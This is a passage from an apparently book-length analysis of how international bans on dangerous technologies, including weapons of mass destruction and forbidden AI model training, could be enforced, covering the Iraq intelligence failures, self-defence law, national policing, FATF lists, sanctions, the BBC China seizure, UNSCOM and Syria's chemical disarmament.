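The new evidence was weaker. Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, though specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets. Documents purporting to show a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries, as the IAEA told the Security Council two weeks before the war. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on nearly a hundred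 reports from him but gave the Americans almost no access to him. The reports could not corroborate one another because they all came from the same source, and in 2011 he admitted that he had invented the story.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme, but wanted more time. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, although Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended. Troops did find chemical shells from before 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgments about these weapons.

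The inspectors provided an independent second check, and their findings correctly suggested that there was no violation. But many analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. If inspectors are as likely to find nothing in a guilty country as in an innocent one, finding nothing cannot lower the odds of guilt, however often they repeat the inspection.

The SIPRI study had described a related weakness in 1985. Junior analysts pass on too many false signals because they fear missing something, and the officials above them filter out whatever does not fit their leaders' beliefs. The study recommended an internal group to argue the opposite case, but warned that political pressure could corrupt that too. Iraq was also less urgent than Al-Shifa, where officials feared an attack within weeks. American intelligence agencies thought in 2002 that Iraq was years from a nuclear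 weapon unless it could get the material from abroad, so several more months of inspection would have added little risk.

### The Charter and the Caroline

Even with good evidence of a violation, the UN Charter bars states from using or threatening force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. The Council first decides under Article 39 whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for provisional measures (Article 40), impose sanctions (Article 41), or authorise force if it considers sanctions inadequate (Article 42). Because a threat to the peace is enough, the Council may lawfully order a preventive strike to stop a danger that may arise later.

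A state acting alone has much less freedom to use force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. On a literal reading, the victim must wait for the attack. Many lawyers and governments allow a state to act slightly sooner, citing an older precedent. In 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

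A pre-emptive strike on an enemy that is about to attack can pass Webster's test, but a preventive strike against a more distant threat almost never can. Enriching uranium or training an AI model is not an armed attack, even where a treaty forbids it, and any attack that follows may be years away, which leaves time to try other means. The Council applied the strict view in Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

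The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued for relaxing the requirement of imminence. Armies and fleets give warning when they mobilise, but a terrorist group or a hostile state can hide a weapon of mass destruction and use it without notice. The strategy argued that the greater the possible harm, the stronger the case for acting before anyone knows the time and place of the attack. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that the test for imminence should consider the likely scale of the harm and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. This fits the idea of breakout time quite well, because the last chance to stop a state from building a bomb may come before it moves the uranium, long before anyone plans to use the bomb.

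In 2004, a panel of former statesmen and officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General gave the standard argument against attacking without Security Council approval when a danger is not imminent. The government has time to put its evidence to the Council, and if the Council refuses, there is still time to try persuasion and deterrence. The panel also wrote, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." India and Pakistan, for example, could each claim the right to attack the other's arsenal, which would give each more reason to strike first.

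The panel's reply is weakest where a permanent member protects the violator, or where the last chance to act will pass before the Council decides. Bethlehem's point about timing is sound in such cases. But a looser test of imminence lets the government that feels threatened judge its own evidence, and a country with some of the best intelligence services in the world made the errors over Sudan and Iraq. The case for relaxing the test would be stronger if someone other than the attacker had to confirm the facts.

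### Vetoes, majorities and advance agreement

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. It gives the clearest legal authority and can be quick when the members agree. The Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, in August 1990, but took nearly four months to authorise force. The Council cannot act against a permanent member, or against an ally that a permanent member chooses to protect.

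No single state can veto a decision that a treaty body makes by majority vote, which is why the American Baruch Plan of 1946 rejected the veto for nuclear violations. The IAEA's 35-member Board decides by majority, and in 2005 it found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. But the Board cannot order an attack. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations override those of other treaties, so a treaty body seeking to use force without the Security Council would have to argue that the target state had consented by joining the treaty.

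The African Union's members have agreed that their heads of state may, by a two-thirds vote, send troops into a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. In December 2015, the Union's security council proposed a force of 5,000 for Burundi. No single government could veto the force, but Burundi objected, and the heads of state declined to send it because too few of them wanted to fight their way in.

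The parties can also agree on a response in advance, so that inaction no longer blocks it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint of serious violation would bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but had no way to veto their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China disputed that the sanctions were valid, and the advance agreement could not make either government enforce them.

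### Sohn's tribunals

Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, designed a system in which courts would check the evidence before anyone acted on it. He described it in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. He reasoned that a treaty becomes worthless if each party may decide the scope of its own obligations. A disarmament organisation would carry out inspections, and an international tribunal would settle disputes between the organisation and governments.

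One version had eight regional courts of three judges, none from the region concerned, so that a court could act near the place of an emergency. Above them sat an appeal court with three Western, three Communist and three neutral judges. Inspectors would need the tribunal's permission to exceed their quota of visits, and would have to show reasonable cause to suspect a prohibited activity. The tribunal could order a state or a company to halt suspicious work while it heard the case, and it could also restrain the inspectors. Private owners could complain too, even before the organisation had acted, whereas the owners of Al-Shifa never got such a hearing.

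Sohn wanted penalties to match the violation and to increase gradually. If a company broke the rules, the organisation would first ask the host state to stop the violation and punish those responsible. The organisation could appeal to the tribunal if the local courts were too lenient, and collect any fine from the company's property abroad. A government whose officials had been careless would get a fixed period to put things right. Other states would cut off a government's trade and loans and freeze its foreign assets only if that government had itself committed a major violation, lost its case and refused to obey.

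He expected economic sanctions to work against most countries, but perhaps not against a superpower or its close allies. Against those states, his last resort was to threaten to cancel the treaty and, if that failed, to rearm enough to restore the balance. The tribunal would first have to agree that the violation justified withdrawal, though in an emergency it could let states begin rearming while it heard the case.

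His system would supply the independent confirmation that was missing in 1998. But its final sanction, cancelling the treaty, is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense and would not stop the violator's project. If the treaty bans a technology too dangerous for anyone to have, cancellation would also free other states to build it.

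## Relying on the host state's own police

Sohn's disarmament organisation would have asked the host state to deal with a company that broke the rules. Today's bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treat private violators in much the same way. Governments agree on a prohibition, each makes violating it a crime at home, and national police and courts enforce the law. None of these treaties gives an international body officers who can arrest a suspect.

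### From treaty to criminal law

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out the arrangement. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, every party must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids governments to do. The law must also cover the country's own citizens abroad. Governments must give one another legal help, and each must set up an office to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

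By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported passing a law, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). In 130 of them, the law covered all the basic measures, such as definitions, penalties and controls on the most dangerous chemicals. That number was 107 in 2013, so it has grown by about two states a year. At that rate, the other 63 would need more than 30 years to catch up.

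Governments report these numbers themselves, and some have trouble keeping track of their own laws. Of the 27 states with no reported law, only 9 answered the latest request for information. A law can also fall behind the treaty. In 2019 the parties agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, the type used against a former Russian spy in England the year before, to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later the OPCW could count only 82 states whose national laws reflected it.

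The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so it relies even more heavily on national law. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, describes Article IV as a duty to "self-enforce". The duty covers private laboratories as well as government ones, and a new government inherits it when the old one falls.

### Resolution 1540

In February 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, which had no comprehensive export control law at the time. That April, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) closed such gaps on paper by requiring every state to adopt and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also protect dangerous materials, police their borders and control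 exports. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, the resolution binds every state because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

According to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, 185 states had submitted a first report by August 2025 and 8 had not. But a report may describe very little. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export control laws, 22 years after the resolution.

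A committee of the Council monitors this with the help of a group of experts, which should have nine members but had six in March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent monitor of the Council's work. That is one expert for every 32 states. The experts can only advise a government that has no such law, not force it to pass one.

Some governments also object to the source of the duty. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records Indonesia's unease at the Security Council acting as a legislature and Cuba's complaint that the resolution's wording was deliberately ambiguous. The research institute Chatham House thinks states must treat such a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up the question. Even if a government must comply, an official who thinks the rule is illegitimate may enforce it slowly.

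### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts more pressure on governments, even though it isn't based on a treaty. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 standards now also require governments to freeze the assets of people and firms under UN sanctions for helping weapons programmes. Teams from other countries assess each government's laws and, separately, whether those laws work.

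The FATF may put a country with serious gaps on its public "grey list", which had 20 names in October 2025. Its "black list" then consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks read the lists and become wary of customers from listed places. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing cuts foreign capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

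That is enough to change what some governments do. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In that period its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism, after he had spent much of the previous decade free.

But the lists have improved laws more than practice. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations across its standards. In 2025 it found that only 16% were reasonably effective at enforcing UN financial sanctions against weapons programmes. The two figures measure different things, since the second concerns one of the harder tasks, but the gap is a reason not to treat the OPCW's count of laws as evidence that police can enforce them. North Korea has been on the black list since 2011 and has kept building nuclear weapons.

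### Why Interpol makes no arrests

Interpol links the police forces of 196 countries, but it has no detectives who cross borders to catch criminals, because its members never gave it that power. Its constitution requires it to promote cooperation between national police "within the limits of the laws existing in the different countries". When one force wants a fugitive, Interpol can circulate a red notice, which is a request for the others to find and provisionally arrest that person. Each country decides whether a notice is sufficient grounds for an arrest.

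Governments have reasons for not giving Interpol powers of arrest. Some have used red notices to pursue exiled critics, and such powers would make that abuse far more dangerous. Article 3 of Interpol's constitution also bars it from any political or military activity. Interpol can help to find a smuggler, but this rule would make it hard for it to act against a government's own weapons project.

### What local police do well

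Local police are already in place, and they far outnumber UN peacekeepers. A UN survey found a median of about 300 officers per 100,000 people, which suggests more than 20 million worldwide, while the UN has had well under 100,000 peacekeepers in recent years. Local officers speak the language, know who rents which warehouse, and can obtain electricity bills and customs records without asking a foreign government. They can also start work while a violator is still buying equipment. Companies help at that stage. For example, UNODA reports that DHL, which ships to more than 220 countries and territories, checks its shipments and customers against sanctions lists.

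A police search also does much less harm than an air strike if the suspicion is wrong. By the rule in the previous section, if bombing an innocent site does a tenth of the harm it would prevent at a guilty one, bombing is better than doing nothing once the chance of guilt exceeds about 9%. If a search does a hundredth of the harm of a bombing, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Courts usually want stronger grounds than that before they issue a warrant, but police can still act on evidence far too weak to justify a strike.

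Courts can also correct the police. In 2014 the US Supreme Court overturned the chemical weapons conviction of Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The judges thought Congress had not meant a law against chemical warfare to cover what she did.

And when the host state's own officers do the work, nobody has to decide whether the UN Charter permits an attack.

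Japan had nearly all these advantages against Aum Shinrikyo, and its police still came too late. In June 1994 members of the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In November they found traces of sarin production in soil near the sect's compound, but making sarin was not yet a crime, and they were wary of moving against a registered religion. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but two days before it the sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13. About 2,500 officers then carried out the raid, and parliament banned sarin the following month.

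With an Article VII law, the police would have had a reason to go in earlier, but they still would not have known whom to suspect in June.

### Three ways the host state fails

Some states cannot enforce the ban. They may lack a law, trained officers, or control over the area where the violator works. Outsiders mostly see silence and delay, and sometimes a request for help. In 2025 the 1540 committee had 33 such requests from 24 countries. The OPCW found that 25 of the 27 states that had not reported a law had told it of a draft, though some drafts had been stalled for years.

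Some states could act but choose not to. The clearest sign is that the police know the suspect's name and address and nothing happens, or that a trial produces no result. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan the day after his confession. The government kept him under house arrest for five years but never let the IAEA or American investigators question him in person. Khan was a national hero for his part in building Pakistan's bomb, and a trial might have revealed how much the army knew. Courts in Switzerland, Germany and South Africa convicted some of his associates, but mostly gave them light or suspended sentences.

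In the worst case, the state itself is the violator and its police guard the project. Such a government may still have a law on the books, answer letters and send a delegate to every meeting, so outsiders have to look for declarations that do not match the samples, explanations that keep changing, and visas refused to particular inspectors. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Bashar al-Assad, and the OPCW's staff doubted its declaration for years. The full list came out only because Assad's government fell. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, its successor amended the declaration in June 2026 to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that Assad's government had left out.

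Roberts noted in 2001 that arms controllers had come to see a fundamental difference between securing compliance from willing states and from unwilling ones. But early on, the two kinds of state can look the same. An unanswered letter may mean that the official responsible has left and nobody has replaced him, or that somebody has decided not to answer.

An offer of help partly distinguishes a government that lacks capacity from one that is unwilling to act, because the first usually has reason to accept. But a dishonest government can also accept help, for example by sending its customs officers on a training course. A better test is to give the government an address and a date by which to search it. Officials protecting the violator must then either allow the search or reveal their unwillingness. However, the request may warn the violator, and each exchange of letters uses up some of the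 breakout time.

### Complementarity at the International Criminal Court

If the host state fails, somebody has to decide when others may take over. The most developed rule for this is complementarity, which the International Criminal Court applies when it tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under Article 17 of the court's statute, judges must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. They may take the case if the state is unwilling, for instance because it is shielding the suspect or dragging out the proceedings, or unable, because its justice system has largely collapsed or cannot get hold of the accused or the evidence. If no state is investigating or prosecuting, the court may take the case without showing that any state is unwilling or unable.

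In June 2011 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of Libya's ruler, and Abdullah al-Senussi, the head of military intelligence. After the revolution the new government wanted to try both men itself. The judges let Libya try al-Senussi but not Gaddafi, partly because a militia in the town of Zintan was holding Gaddafi and would not hand him over. The same state could therefore be able to try one suspect and unable to try another held a short distance away. It is sensible to judge a host state's police case by case too.

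The appeal judges decided the two cases in May and July 2014, about three years after the warrants. Libya never handed Gaddafi over, and the court has no police of its own to arrest him.

The rule has much to recommend it as a model because the host state gets the first chance to act, someone other than the accuser decides whether it has failed, and the criteria are public. But the crimes the court can try do not include building a forbidden weapon or training a forbidden AI model, and its procedure takes years, which is too slow to stop a project that takes months. A body that applied the same criteria to weapons projects would have to decide within days and have people to send to intervene.

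### The "unwilling or unable" test

A similar phrase appears in the law on the use of force, where the threatened state itself judges whether it applies. Some governments claim that if an armed group attacks from another country's territory, and that country is unwilling or unable to stop it, the victim may use force there without the host's consent. The United States made this claim to the UN in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria.

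The American lawyer Ashley Deeks examined the test in *"Unwilling or Unable"* (2012). She traced it to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces sheltering in a neutral state that did not expel them. She found many states using the idea but little agreement on what it required, and no clear case of a state saying that it followed the test out of legal obligation. She therefore proposed that the threatened state should normally seek the host's consent or cooperation. If it considers acting alone, it should ask the host to deal with the group, allow reasonable time, and then fairly assess the host's capacity, plans and past conduct.

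Asking the host state first can ruin an operation. In May 2011 American forces flew into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden without telling the Pakistani government, because officials in Washington feared that somebody would warn him. Deeks allows states not to ask when they face this risk. An exception like this seems unavoidable, but any government that wants to skip the request can say it feared a leak.

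Roughly ten states had explicitly endorsed the "unwilling or unable" test by 2016, but others reject it. At a Security Council discussion that Mexico organised in February 2021, China said that a state needs the host's consent before using force against an armed group there, and Brazil and Mexico warned against stretching the right of self-defence. Objectors note that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not mention unwilling or unable hosts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. On that view, bombing a country that has attacked nobody is unlawful, even if its police are weak. Objectors also suspect, with some reason, that strong states will decide when weak ones may be bombed.

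Even as its supporters define it, the test does not cover most violations of a technology ban, because it presupposes an actual or imminent armed attack by the group in question. People running a secret laboratory have not yet attacked anyone, so an enforcer would need both this test and Bethlehem's looser idea of imminence. Governments that reject one are likely to reject the other.

A treaty could avoid much of the argument by including Deeks's steps, with deadlines and an outside body to judge the host state's answer. States that joined would have consented in advance, so the remaining disputes would be with states that stayed out.

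### Police compared with an international force

The alternative is a supranational force, commanded by an international body rather than by any state. No such force exists, so the comparison below rests partly on judgement. For each of the four kinds of violator, it shows which approach would do better or what the main difficulty would be.

| Violator | Speed | Reach | Legitimacy | Cost | Danger of abuse |
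|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group in a cooperative state | police | police | police | police far cheaper | lower with police |
| Group in a weak state | force, if based nearby | force | similar, if the host invites the force | police cheaper, even with foreign aid | high with both |
| State without nuclear weapons | force | force | force, if the state accepted it by treaty | that of a war | high with a force this strong |
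| Nuclear-armed state | neither | neither | disputed | possibly nuclear war | highest |

In a cooperative state, an outside force would mostly get in the way. After the Security Council approves a peacekeeping mission, the UN aims to deploy it within 30 days, or 90 for a complicated one, and often misses those targets. A standing force would be quicker, but it could not have a team within a few minutes' drive of every laboratory unless it became a second police force worldwide.

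An international force has most to offer in a weak state, but even there the record is mixed. In 2013 the Council gave UN troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo an intervention brigade of about 3,000, with orders to neutralise armed groups. Together with the Congolese army, it defeated the M23 rebels that year. The rebels were fighting again by 2022, with support from Rwanda according to UN experts, and in January 2025 they took the city of Goma despite a UN mission that cost around a billion dollars a year. The brigade might have been adequate for a narrower job, such as seizing one laboratory. Foreign money and training for the local police cost much less but take years to show results.

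If the state is the violator, its police are useless for enforcement, and the intervention force would have to be able to defeat its army. Against a nuclear-armed state, the force could not count on winning without unacceptable harm.

The danger of abuse by national police is different in kind from the danger of abuse by a supranational force. A worldwide ban gives every government, including repressive ones, a respectable reason to watch its scientists and search their offices. A dictator can arrest a critic for possessing banned chemicals. But there are nearly 200 national police forces, and no one can take control of them all at once. A faction that gained control of a supranational force strong enough for the third row of the table could threaten many countries at the same time.

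### Whether policing needs global governance

Bostrom claims that preventive policing at home is not enough to protect against the worst technologies unless global governance makes every state do it. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose would-be mass murderers are spread evenly over 193 states, and the police stop 99.9% of attempts in 190 of them and none in the other three. About one attempt in 60 then succeeds. The three lax states account for 94% of the successes, so perfect policing in the other 190 would prevent only 6% of them. Raising the three to 99.9% would cut the overall success rate to one in 1,000.

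Attempts are unrealistically assumed to be spread evenly across states. Many states with poor policing also have few laboratories, specialists or suppliers, so they produce fewer attempts than the calculation assumes. But people can move between countries. Aum Shinrikyo bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, looked into mining uranium there and, as Australian police later concluded, tested sarin on the sheep. If violators seek out the three lax states, nearly every attempt succeeds.

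Bostrom's claim is strongest for a technology that a few people can carry with them and supply from ordinary shops. It is weaker where the work needs rare equipment, because the states that make the equipment can refuse to sell it. AI chips come from a very concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and domestic police in the coalition's member countries find existing chips, while tracking and export controls cover new ones. They think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in the other potential developers or hold back their work. Their plan would need a few governments to cooperate closely and most others to tolerate it, which is much less demanding than Bostrom's guarantee that every state will comply. But it would become less effective as dangerous models came to need fewer chips.

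Japan's experience casts doubt on the other half of the claim. A rich, orderly country with a capable police force missed a sect that had already killed people with nerve gas, and 99.9% is a very generous figure for any police force. Global governance can require every state to police as well as the best ones do, but even that standard may be too low for Bostrom's worst technologies.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges all states to police private groups, but there is no quick way to deal with a government that ignores this duty. Pressure on such a government does not have to be military. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has changed some governments' behaviour by putting their countries on a list that banks fear. However, Pakistan took four years to get off that list, and North Korea has made little effort to do so.

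## Pressure, forced inspection and sabotage short of bombing

If a host state will not enforce a ban on its own territory, outsiders can do a good deal short of bombing. The table lists five methods, roughly in ascending order of force. Built-in shut-off comes last, although it would need almost no force, because it barely exists yet.

| Method | Speed | Reach | Reversible? | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
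| Sanctions | days to impose, years to work | whatever the violator buys or sells abroad | yes | trade takes other routes and the work goes on |
| Interdiction of supplies | days or weeks, with good intelligence | goods in transit | yes, by returning the goods | the goods arrive, perhaps unnoticed |
| Inspection under threat | months to years | any site the inspectors can enter | not once they destroy something | locked gates, changing declarations, or a later attack |
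| Cyber sabotage | long preparation, then minutes | machines whose software the attacker knows | no, but the owner can replace the machines | output recovers |
| Built-in shut-off | minutes, or until the licence runs out | equipment that contains it | yes | equipment runs without permission |

### Sanctions

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait. Sanctions are among the quickest responses to a violation to order, but they can take many years to change what a government does.

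Investigators had linked Libya to the bombings of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 and a French one over Niger in 1989. Hart and Kile recount in *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that the UN Security Council banned arms sales and air travel to the country in 1992 because it would not cooperate. Libya held out for seven years before handing over two suspects in April 1999, and the Council then suspended the sanctions. Separate American sanctions, in force since 1986, did more lasting damage because much of Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment. The head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had been going to junkyards for parts to recondition.

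Meanwhile the weapons programme went on. In September 2000 Libya received two advanced centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and it ordered 10,000 more. General trade sanctions work mainly by giving the violator something to bargain for. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator with North Korea in 1994, thought sanctions had been instrumental in bringing its leaders to a deal. That deal froze the country's plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

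A government can lift sanctions in a day, which makes them useful in negotiations. But the embargo on Iraq impoverished millions of people who had no say in their government's weapons, and lifting it later did not undo the harm.

### The seizure on the BBC China

Interdiction, the seizure of supplies on their way to a violator, stops only the shipments that somebody catches. In September 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a ship would soon leave a Gulf port with centrifuge parts for Libya, according to Dawn. The German authorities told the German owner of the ship, the *BBC China*, who had it diverted to Italy after it passed through the Suez Canal. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, recounts that at Taranto on 4 October, American and Italian officials reportedly gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The ship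 had been less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*.

The operation was quick because the owner cooperated. In December 2002 Spanish forces had boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States had no clear legal right to keep the cargo, so it let the ship continue.

Officials in the Bush administration credited the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement of 2003 under which governments help one another stop such cargoes, and Hart and Kile do the same. But Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, quotes John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, as saying that the operation was separate from the initiative and grew out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. Wolf's account seems more likely, since a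 foreign official familiar with the operation confirmed it and Washington later softened its claim. The initiative gives governments no new legal powers. The seizure at Taranto depended on knowing which five containers to open, and Western intelligence had informers inside the network.

On 19 December, eleven weeks after the seizure, Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let foreigners dismantle them. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role". According to the Arms Control Association, an American intelligence official told reporters that the seizure had not prompted the decision, since talks were already under way.

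In secret meetings in May 1999, Libya offered to give up its weapons programmes, but the Americans were then more interested in Lockerbie. The head of Libyan intelligence made the British a similar offer in March 2003, a few days before the invasion of Iraq. The seizure therefore cannot explain why Libya wanted a deal. But HeraldNet reports that Libya did not set a date for American and British experts to visit its weapons sites until after the seizure. The experts first visited that same month.

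The seizure had little physical effect. RUSI estimates that the plant Libya had ordered, with 10,000 centrifuges, needed around a million parts. The containers held several thousand, or less than 1%. The seizure mattered more as proof, because Libya could no longer play down its enrichment programme and Western governments could show what they knew without exposing their informers. The seizure probably made the disarmament faster and more complete, but did not cause it.

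Even with informers, Western intelligence missed a shipment of parts that reached Libya in March 2004, according to a report carried by Business Recorder. The shipment had escaped the authorities who stopped the *BBC China*, and inspectors learned of it because Libya told them.

Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, may also have had less to give up than it seemed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, argues in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that the programme was failing and unlikely to produce a weapon. Much of Khan's equipment had barely been unpacked. However, Gaddafi's son and the head of the programme both told her it had been five years from success. If Gaddafi believed that too, he thought he was giving up something valuable.

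Gaddafi also needed to believe that he would keep his position if he disarmed. The book chapter *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that there was nothing to negotiate about until the United States stopped trying to overthrow him. Libya repeatedly asked for reassurance but did not get the formal security guarantee it wanted. According to his son, one of Gaddafi's main worries was that Western powers might support an uprising once the weapons programme was gone. They did support one in 2011, and rebels killed him. Other governments offered a similar deal therefore have good reason to doubt it. The Stimson Center notes that in 2016 North Korea's state news agency cited Libya and Iraq as governments destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

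### The UN Special Commission in Iraq, 1991–1998

The Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and it gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. The embargo would stay in place until Iraq complied.

Inspectors found parts of Iraq's weapons programmes that bombers had missed. When the air war began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty that had been part of the nuclear programme. By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions (some of them empty) and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a factory where Iraq had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin.

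UNSCOM took four years to uncover Iraq's biological programme. It noticed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and this evidence led Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. His defection led Iraq to confess that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and to direct inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm.

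Iraq let inspectors in mostly when it feared the consequences of refusing. In June 1991 guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the bomb programme. The inspectors left with the documents after the Council objected and the United States threatened to use force. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft. American, British and French planes bombed air defences in the south, and American cruise missiles hit a factory that had served the nuclear programme. Iraq allowed the flights again within days.

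By 1997 Iraq had less to gain by giving way. In March of that year Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Like Gaddafi, Saddam needed to know what he would get for complying, and it seemed he would get very little. The Council was also divided. In February 1998, with American forces gathering in the Gulf, the UN Secretary-General negotiated access to Saddam's palaces. Iraq stopped cooperating again in August, then gave way in November when American bombers were already in the air. Each confrontation required a large American deployment, while Iraq could start another whenever it liked by turning inspectors away from a building.

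UNSCOM also depended on governments' intelligence services. It had no satellites or agents, so it borrowed an American U-2 spy plane and had help from Israeli analysts. From 1996 its inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how guards were moving hidden material. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for its own purposes. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and the reports partly supported the accusation.

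The Council replaced UNSCOM that December with a new commission, whose inspectors were paid by the UN instead of by their own governments. The new body was to receive intelligence from governments without giving them any in return. This protects an inspectorate's reputation, but it may lead governments to share less.

UNSCOM's work had ended a year earlier. In mid-December 1998 its chairman reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections and withdrew his staff. American and British forces then bombed Iraq for four nights in Operation Desert Fox, using aircraft and more than 400 cruise missiles. Only about a dozen of the roughly 100 targets were sites that developed or produced weapons. Most of the rest belonged to the air defences, the security services and the military command. The American commander said the attack had set back Iraq's missile programme by a year or two.

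David Kay, who later led the search for Iraq's weapons, thought the bombing had achieved more than that, because the weapons programmes never regained momentum. But the same search found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years before the bombing, so there was little for the bombs to stop. The attack also deprived the enforcers of their best source of information, because no inspector returned for almost four years. American and British analysts relied instead on the bad evidence that led to the 2003 invasion. Accepting obstructed inspections would also have done harm, since every government watching would have learned that obstruction worked. Even so, inspectors who could enter some buildings would have been more useful in 2002 than the damage done in 1998.

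### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb the forces of President Bashar al-Assad, then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove his chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Norwegian and Danish ships carried most of this away, and an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea. The last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, ten months after the attack, while the civil war continued.

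Bombing could not have destroyed most of that stock without risking releasing poison near towns. Russia's role was probably decisive, because it protected Assad, proposed the bargain and pressed him to accept it. Iraq had no comparable patron backing its disarmament.

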